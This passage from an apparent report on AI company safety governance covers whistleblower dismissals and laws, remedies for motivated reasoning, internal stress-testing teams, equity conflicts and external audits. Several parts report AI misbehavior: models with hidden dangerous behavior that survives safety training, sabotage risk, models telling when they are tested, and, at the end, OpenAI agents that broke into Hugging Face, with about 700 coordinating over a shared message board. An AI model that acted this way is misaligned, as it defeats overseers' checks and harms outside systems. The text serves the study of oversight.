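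Koch and his coauthors, who help whistleblowers, stress that two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside evaluator. A company can consistently welcome evaluators on agreed terms and forbid private exchanges with them, though the timing looks bad. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought OpenAI had disclosed too little about the type of information involved to justify such a damaging step.

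The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking, whichever account is right. If employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, their safest course is to avoid outside researchers altogether. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining which conduct broke which rule, and it could probably do so without revealing the information itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for sharing a document with outside researchers, and that he had removed anything sensitive first. He had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her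 for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so these cases could look like a pattern even without retaliation. If four in five safety employees raise a serious concern in a given year, about four in five of those whom the company dismisses for unrelated reasons will have raised one. To detect retaliation, an investigator would have to compare dismissal rates among similar employees who did and didn't raise concerns.

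### What departures can't show

Public resignation letters are a poor guide to how many employees share the writer's view. Suppose two companies have 5,000 employees each. At the first, 2 percent of staff are deeply worried, and one in ten of them resigns with a public letter. At the second, 20 percent are deeply worried, and one in a hundred of them does so. Both companies produce ten letters, although the second has ten times as many worried employees. Employees who are satisfied with their company's caution seldom write letters about it.

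Confidentiality also makes even an accurate letter vague. Robinson may know of a particular test that OpenAI cut short, but he can't necessarily describe it, so he writes about "culture" instead. A vague charge is hard to verify and hard for the company to refute. Outsiders can best weigh charges that have a document or a date attached, like those about the exit agreements.

People who resign have motives too. Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and anyone who gives up a good job has a reason to believe that leaving was right. Some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that everyone who resigns for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. These readers suspected that people start objecting on principle once they no longer need to work.

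That suspicion fits two explanations. Someone who first sees the danger after cashing out may have been affected by motivated reasoning until their money no longer depended on the answer. Someone who saw it all along but waited until they could speak without risking their money was suppressing their view. Telling the two apart would require private notes or messages from before they sold their shares, because the sale dates alone fit both explanations. Kokotajlo's case is easier to interpret because he risked his money before he knew that OpenAI would back down.

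### What the law protects

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger, usually at their own workplace. The main legal protections for AI staff differ in whom they cover and what those people may report.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees; a version in the defense bill would add contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants |
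| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act |
| To whom | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The employer or the government | The employer, the authorities or, in some cases, the public |
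| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection. Few of the people in this section would clearly have benefited. Cunningham's research on jobs and Hitzig's worries about advertising don't involve a catastrophic risk by this definition. Coxon trained models, so a court might decide that assessing risk wasn't his job. Korbak probably had the right kind of job, but METR is neither his manager nor a government body.

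That last restriction isn't unique to SB 53. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Under such a law, an employee could hand trade secrets to any organization that called itself a safety group. But few officials can evaluate a technical warning as well as METR can, and an official who doesn't understand a report may not act on it. A law could protect only disclosures to government-approved evaluators.

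US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, wrote in August that the defense bill gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also praised the proposal for banning agreements, signed before any dispute arises, that force whistleblowers into private arbitration.

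EU law protects employees most by putting the burden of proof on the employer. If someone reports a breach and is then treated badly, the employer has to show that it had another reason for the treatment. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, the company would have to produce its evidence. But these rules come from a European directive that national courts apply, so a researcher in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

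### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation, because a judge can compare what a company did with what the law requires. A judge has no such standard for assessing a danger. Suppose one of the six reviewers at the invented company thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the new model will help someone start an epidemic, while the other five put it at 0.1 percent. No law sets an acceptable probability, and the judge would have to decide whether the 3 percent estimate was reasonable when experts disagree.

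The federal proposal borrows its "substantial and specific" standard from the law for government employees. Courts consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees don't have to wait for a catastrophe. But an unlikely disaster with no clear date would rate highly only on seriousness, and many of the worst dangers from AI fit that description. A looser standard, however, could protect anyone who disclosed company secrets after losing an argument about a launch.

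Another approach is to make more dangers count as legal violations. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may break the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the invented company has promised safeguards above a threshold in its framework, launching without them could be a violation that the reviewer may report. But the company can make the same launch lawful by revising its framework.

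Motivated reasoning creates a further gap. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Sincere self-deception counts as good faith by definition, so a whistleblower would have to show that the company's judgment was unreasonable, which is hardest when the evidence is ambiguous.

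### What companies promise

OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and the company runs an anonymous hotline. In 2024, Senator Schatz's office released a letter asking whether OpenAI followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report suspected violations of the policy. It also promised not to use agreements that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

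California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and inform officers and directors every quarter. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning, but it doesn't help much if the directors share the manager's reasons for wanting to launch.

These promises also don't settle the main dispute over the recent dismissals. OpenAI and the researchers agree that the company shouldn't punish people for raising concerns, but they disagree about whether it did. If only the company investigates, an employee deciding whether to speak up has to trust the people they may be about to accuse.

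### Protection and cash rewards

Research on corporate fraud shows how much outsiders depend on employees to expose it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of the cases to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

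Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect a share of what it recovers, and this matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care may differ in other ways and the study could include only frauds that somebody discovered.

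Later studies reached similar conclusions. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis found that lawsuits over fraud in Medicare, the public health insurance program, saved the government several times as much by deterring fraud as they recovered in settlements. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) found that accounting fraud became less likely after the SEC began paying for tips. In laboratory experiments by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020), rewards made people more willing to report and didn't substantially weaken their other motives.

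In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed people about hypothetical cases and found that a reward can be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already feel a strong moral duty to report. Many safety researchers may feel such a duty. A reward would also give dissenters a financial incentive, so a company could accuse them of the motivated reasoning they attribute to it.

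Rewards are also hard to offer for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because they usually come out of a penalty. Even when a company has broken the law, the reward may be too small. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Even at 30 percent, an employee who would forfeit $3 million in unvested shares would need a penalty of at least $10 million to break even, and the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The SEC's program could matter more now that Anthropic has listed, since it could pay an employee who proved that the company had deliberately misled investors about a model's danger, though not one who reported an honest mistake.

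Reducing what employees lose by speaking up may suit AI companies better than increasing the reward for it. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints when their states increased unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. Unemployment benefits are trivial compared with an AI researcher's equity, but a company could get a similar effect by letting people who resign over a documented safety concern keep their unvested shares, with someone outside the company deciding who qualifies.

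## Internal red teams and reviewers without a stake

Employees shouldn't have to resign to get an objection heard, and a company can make objecting part of someone's job. In AI, a red team usually attacks a model, for instance by trying to trick it into explaining how to make a virus. At the invented company, that would only have given the six reviewers more results to interpret, when they already had alarming results and had reasoned badly about them. A red team that attacked their argument would have asked why they looked for flaws in the two passes and not in the three failures.

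Only the second kind of red team directly addresses motivated reasoning. The first can still help, because clear evidence leaves less room for a convenient interpretation.

### Considering the opposite

A person can apply the simplest remedy alone. *Considering the Opposite* (Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, 1984) reports the experiment behind Kunda's point that telling people to be objective doesn't help. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side normally rates the study that supports its view as better research and comes away more convinced. Asking people to be as fair as a judge or juror didn't prevent this. The bias disappeared among those who asked themselves, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if the same methods had produced the opposite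 result.

Anthropic could have used that question in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Before calling back the five employees with alarming answers, someone could have asked whether the company would have called them if their answers had been just as inconsistent but reassuring.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried a different exercise with the motorcycle lawsuit. After reading the file, one group learned that litigants tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. Plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions of the judge's award differed by an average of $4,674 in this group, compared with $21,783 in the control group. In this group, 4 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent in the control group. The instructions made it fairly obvious what the researchers hoped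 to see, but the participants were also bargaining over real money.

Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reports that two similar exercises failed. People who only read about the bias were just as biased as before, although they got better at guessing their opponent's prediction, apparently because they expected the bias to affect the other person. Writing an essay that argued the opponent's case didn't help either, and may have widened the gap slightly, perhaps because people who set out the other side's arguments can't resist answering them. A training course on motivated reasoning therefore probably wouldn't help a safety team much, but requiring the team to list the weakest points in its own argument might.

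Anthropic included something like this list in its first full report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which focused on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) conceded that it was not highly confident that its tests had drawn out the model's full ability to carry out sabotage. It also listed safeguards it did not yet have, and estimated that a monitoring system that covered most internal use and could stop the model could cut the risk more than tenfold.

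In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007 and cited a study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, *Back to the Future* (1989), as showing that it makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The study doesn't support that claim, because it never checked whether the reasons were correct. It asked people to explain events that were either certain or only possible, and set in either the past or the future. People gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, when the event was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference.

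A premortem should therefore begin by assuming that "the model has helped someone start an epidemic" rather than by asking "what could go wrong?" In a later experiment with 178 people, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan for handling a flu outbreak more than ordinary criticism did. That would help an overconfident team, but it would also make a team with a good plan less confident.

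### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they privately think. In a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on this technique, Charles Schwenk (1990) found that groups and individuals made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. A more elaborate method, in which people also heard a complete counterproposal, had no clear advantage over the recommendation alone. Criticism seems to help even when the critic is only playing a part, at least in business exercises that take an hour or two.

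Sincere critics may help more than assigned ones. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups that included a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to produce more and better solutions, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate actually held the assigned view. People may feel no need to reconsider if they think a critic is performing. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

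*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether disagreement makes groups examine evidence more fairly, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same option mostly asked for further information that supported it. Including someone who preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

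A company can't assign someone to disagree sincerely. It has to hire people who disagree, keep them, and put them on the right review, and selection effects make all three harder. The sincere dissenters in these experiments also had no career at stake. An employee who has objected to the last four launches may be sincere, but colleagues may learn to treat the fifth objection as a performance.

### Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team

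Anthropic has an internal team whose duties include criticizing the company's safety arguments. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, described the work in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, soon after the company revised its safety policy in October 2024. The team is a second line of defense after the staff who test models and build safeguards. It looks for flaws in their reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy, make a decision.

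The team also deliberately trains models to misbehave. In its best-known experiment, it built models with hidden dangerous behavior and found that standard safety training didn't remove it. Hubinger said that researchers can use models known to be dangerous to test whether a safety argument would catch a real problem, and that such models can provide the concrete evidence needed to justify a pause. Unlike most product teams, this team has a professional interest in finding danger.

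The best record of Anthropic's reviews comes from the report on Opus 4. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR wrote an external one. According to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal reviewers had all the same information as the team that wrote the report. They checked its facts, redid much of the analysis and wrote a critique. They disputed some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also gave them all the text it removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate.

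It is harder to tell what the internal team changed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that drafting the report and working with both sets of reviewers had led them to substantially revise their list of threats. The process had also supported changes to how the company trains models, which were meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it is doing. Outsiders can't separate the internal team's contribution to these changes from METR's or the authors' own. For example, Bowman mentions a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe, but he doesn't say who found it.

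The authors didn't accept every criticism. They thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published anyway because the subject was urgent. Publishing the reviews alongside the report was a good choice because it let readers judge the remaining disagreements for themselves.

The review came too late to affect the launch. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, the main draft went to reviewers in August, and the report appeared in October. Edits after the August draft mostly clarified the existing situation rather than adding safeguards. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 didn't require such a report and treated the exercise as practice, so the team has yet to show in public what it would do if its objection could delay a product.

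Anthropic moved faster for Opus 4.6, whose *Sabotage Risk Report* was due shortly after launch. The Stress-Testing Team again had access to the redacted text. METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review along with the report, so the outside reviewers could build on the internal team's criticism. This probably saved time, but it also makes agreement between the two reviews less informative than if METR had reached its own conclusions first.

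Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic seeks internal feedback on methodological weaknesses and gaps in every risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the feedback and can overrule it. The board and the trust normally receive it only after those two have approved the report. The procedure doesn't name the Stress-Testing Team or commit Anthropic to publishing its reviews. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, but the company doesn't promise to show them the feedback. Not every model comes with a risk report, so Anthropic can launch a model before anyone has reviewed the next full report.

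Hubinger's public estimate of extinction risk is high, so his pessimism is hardly just an assigned role. But he could hold that view and still be too trusting of his own company's arguments about a particular model. One outside critic thought the team might not challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. Hubinger has asked the public what the company should do differently. He said people were welcome to answer that it should shut down, but that he had heard that suggestion before and didn't find it very useful. A team that finds flaws in a report may not be the right one to ask whether the company should be building the model at all.

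### Similar bodies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards. The company's leaders appoint the group's members, receive its recommendation and make the decision, which the board can reverse. Unlike the Stress-Testing Team, the group has to recommend what to do, which gives it more influence but also makes it partly responsible for a launch. Its members may then find it harder to criticize the argument for the next launch.

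Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns similar decisions to internal councils, including one on the safety of very capable AI. The company's Gemini model reports also describe tests run by people outside the development team, who keep their test questions secret from the developers and share only general findings with them. This prevents developers from choosing convenient tests, a problem that an argument's critics might never discover from the finished document. Neither company commits in its framework to publishing reviewers' objections, so outsiders know who reviews the evidence but very little about how often a review changes anything.

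### Evaluators without shares

A company could also try to remove the reason for bias by having the people who judge risk give up their equity. Adam Scholl proposed this in the comments on Carlsmith's November 2025 post about joining Anthropic. Carlsmith was going to help design the character of the company's models, and Scholl thought that, as a basic precaution, people in such a job shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if their work suggested that further training or release was unsafe. Scholl added that evaluators would ideally avoid other AI stocks too, but that they have much more influence over their own employer's value.

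An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that the equity hardly affected their decisions. They said they never thought about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money, and that they would have tried harder to reduce their taxes if they cared that much about their wealth. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The objection is strong, because the hired agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment badly underestimated their own bias. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

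The employee's better argument was that friends, colleagues and status distort judgment far more than owning shares does, and that even living in Berkeley or San Francisco matters perhaps ten times as much as the shares. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible. But as another commenter replied, a large social bias is a reason to plan for that bias too, and doesn't justify keeping the financial one.

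Some commenters thought a critic with shares might be more persuasive inside the company, because they could tell colleagues that a delay would cost the critic money too. The public is less likely to see it that way, since many people already suspect that warnings about extinction are good for business. Scholl had asked Holden Karnofsky a similar question in 2024, in the comments on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. Karnofsky replied that his spouse, Anthropic's president, didn't plan to sell all of her equity, partly because of its voting rights. That is a fair argument for a founder who wants to keep control of a company, but a test designer's few votes would make no difference. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the report on Opus 4 with three other people.

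Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He pointed out that equity can bias people's beliefs, and that even someone who sees a danger clearly may prefer the choice that protects their money. But he kept his right to the shares for the time being, and said he might give them up later. He wanted to be able to donate, and also valued financial security, freedom in his career and the ability to help his family. He noted that refusing equity wouldn't remove every incentive, because employees who want to protect their salary may also avoid making trouble.

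He also worried that if everyone followed the proposal and safety staff had to give up their equity without compensation, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money might switch to that work. Paying evaluators the same total in cash would avoid this, and a two-month delay would no longer cost them a million dollars. But cash would cost the company more in the short run, and evaluators might still expect to lose their jobs if sales collapsed.

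Selling shares has become easier since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, although staff can't yet sell most of theirs. An evaluator who sold after reading an alarming draft could break insider trading law, so the sales would have to follow a schedule set in advance. Anthropic already prohibits external reviewing organizations, the people doing the review, and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. The individuals also may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Its procedure for internal feedback includes no such conditions. The company evidently accepts that a stake can compromise a reviewer, and it could begin by applying the financial part of the rule to the few employees who write or criticize its risk determinations.

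### What remains without the shares

Giving up shares does little to reduce the mission incentive. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment were biased toward their clients even when they were paid a flat fee, and an evaluator paid in cash would still want to believe that their employer makes the world safer. The proposal could even strengthen this incentive among evaluators, because the people most willing to work at an AI company without several million dollars in shares may be those who believe most in its mission.

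Promising the money to charity has a similar problem. According to an employee commenting on Carlsmith's post, Anthropic matches donations by early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity. Suppose one of them has $10 million in shares and pledges half. If the company also gives its match in shares, charities will receive stock worth $20 million. A 10 percent fall in the share price would then cost the employee $500,000 instead of $1 million, but would cost the charities $2 million. If the employee cares about those charities as much as about their own wealth, the pledge has increased their incentive to protect the share price.

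The employee who defended holding equity also said they would want the company to succeed even if they owned no shares, because their colleagues intend to donate to many of the same causes. They estimated that their own shares added only about 1 percent to this altruistic incentive. This is a good reason to doubt that refusing equity would make an altruistic employee neutral, but it doesn't address how the shares affect the employee's self-interest.

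To counter a mission incentive, a company needs reviewers who don't share its view of the mission. It could hire a few researchers who think it should not be building frontier models, give them the same access as the Stress-Testing Team, and guarantee their pay for two years whatever they conclude. They would have a motive to find danger, so the company would have to check their arguments as carefully as anyone else's. But their errors would tend to differ from other employees' errors, and they would be the kind of sincere dissenters who worked best in the experiments.

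### When criticism works and when it becomes a ritual

Critics should be involved early. The litigants who knew their side before reading the file were the most biased, and a reviewer who sees only a finished report is reading evidence that somebody else has already selected. A red team assigned to challenge the argument should therefore see the test plan before the first result, when it can still ask what the company would do if the scores came out the other way. In a review of biases in AI safety, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) distinguish remedies that individuals apply to themselves from those an organization builds into its decisions. Considering the opposite could be either kind of remedy, but people under deadline pressure are more likely to do it if the form has a box for it.

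Critics also need the raw data, enough time to redo some of the analysis, and protection from a manager who dislikes their findings, a risk that the recent dismissals at OpenAI make easy to imagine. They may not need a veto, which can lead a company to choose agreeable critics. Requiring the company to answer each serious objection in writing, and to send the reply to the board before the decision, may be enough to make overruling them uncomfortable.

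Frequent agreement doesn't prove that a review is a formality. Suppose one risk report in ten reaches a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. A team that caught every such case would still endorse five reports in a row 59 percent of the time, so its record would often look the same as that of a team that approved everything. A company could tell the two teams apart by planting a few serious mistakes in a draft and counting how many each team finds. Anthropic already tests its methods for examining models similarly, by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking researchers to discover it.

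The clearest sign that review has become a ritual is that objections change the wording of reports but never a test, a safeguard or a launch date. Another sign is that the same objection returns in report after report. In the 2025 report, Anthropic warned that its newest models could often tell when they were being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. In March, METR (2026) named this problem as the source of its main disagreement with the report on Opus 4.6. The problem is hard, and Anthropic had been working on more realistic tests, so one repetition doesn't show that anyone ignored the warning. If the objection keeps returning while the conclusion stays the same, the board should ask what result would have changed the conclusion.

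## External review

Unlike internal critics, outside reviewers don't work for the company, but it usually chooses them, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back. The best evidence on how much this control matters comes from research on factory pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit on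 average, while a proper one cost up to about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a replacement on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

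Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

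The researchers also sent the engineering colleges to plants under the old system to compare the two. Auditors had placed 73 percent of these plants just below the legal limit for airborne particles, at 75 to 100 percent of it. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

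Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm generally reported more pollution at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system inflated the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings roughly halves it.

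Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they couldn't measure what each part contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Without repeat checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If each plant had a separate one-in-five chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsified reports on ten plants would have had only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check.

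In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state, and plants now pay a fixed price for their audits. The new rules also require a second check of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, so much of what the Gujarat reform prevented was deliberate misreporting, not motivated reasoning. But parts of the reform should also counter sincere bias. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, auditors became more lenient when they merely imagined that a company had hired them, and under the reform no company hires its auditor. A repeat check also exposes a wrong reading whether or not the auditor believed it.

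### Admitting the conflict of interest

A simpler remedy is to keep the arrangement but disclose the conflict of interest to readers, so that they can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

In the experiment, some of the 147 students guessed the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. The other students examined the jars up close and advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers wanted a high guess received a note in large type that said so.

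The jars of coins held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested $16.48, because people tended to underestimate the coins' value. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed one suggested $24.16. Most of the increase was conscious exaggeration. Each adviser also wrote down a private estimate and earned money if it was accurate. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested over $7 more than their private estimates, compared with $3.32 more for those with a hidden conflict.

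Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned, a form of moral licensing. Advisers may also have expected the guessers to discount their advice, and raised it to compensate. The second explanation may be safer, because the evidence for moral licensing in general has weakened since 2005. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations and again concluded that disclosure can backfire.

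Guessers discounted the advice, but not enough. Another experiment in the dissertation suggests this is hard to avoid. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

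Later studies were more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe three. In the first, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience learned the true values afterward. In the second, it worked when people could punish bad advice. In the third, it worked when advisers had a strong professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In the reputation experiment, for example, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so anyone who suggested a figure outside it had clearly lied.

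Cain was defending his own earlier work, but his reply applies well to AI. If a company puts the risk from a model at 1 percent and nothing goes wrong, readers still can't tell whether the right figure was 1 percent or 10 percent. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That offers little reassurance about AI, because competition rewards accuracy only if clients eventually find out which advisers were accurate.

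Disclosure can also make people reluctant to reject advice, because doing so looks like an accusation. The effect is weaker when they can ignore the advice privately. A reviewer working in the company's office may therefore find it harder to express distrust than someone reading a system card at home.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report officially began on March 6, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks, and ended on April 27, so it couldn't have delayed the launch. Starting after the launch also made the model's risk easier to assess, because METR could rely partly on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating risky research.

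Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with more of its evidence, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions in its staff survey. The two sides discussed it in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could check the review before publication and remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have asked where the review was. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

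METR wrote two versions of its review. The first assessed the risk report as it stood, and the second assumed Anthropic would correct both mistakes METR had found in the report's account of the staff survey. The second version therefore lists one fewer significant issue and one fewer minor issue than the first. An appendix explains the difference, but a reader who skipped it would think Anthropic had originally made fewer mistakes.

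The review also challenged Anthropic's reasoning on points unrelated to the survey. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR answered that progress could speed up enormously even without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as biology. Neither point required secret data. Anthropic's staff could have made both, but people who have worked with a threshold for a long time may stop asking whether it measures the right thing.

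METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) separately examines the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR read Anthropic's full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found them largely reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

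Private access also let Anthropic answer criticisms that would otherwise have stood. METR first reported a significant issue with the evidence on whether the model's training rewarded it for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of its training tasks. The scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded the issue to minor. The downgrade was probably fair, but readers have to trust METR's account of results they can't see.

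### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, as is its standard policy for independent assessments, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

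OpenAI gave the investigators more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. This was too much to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

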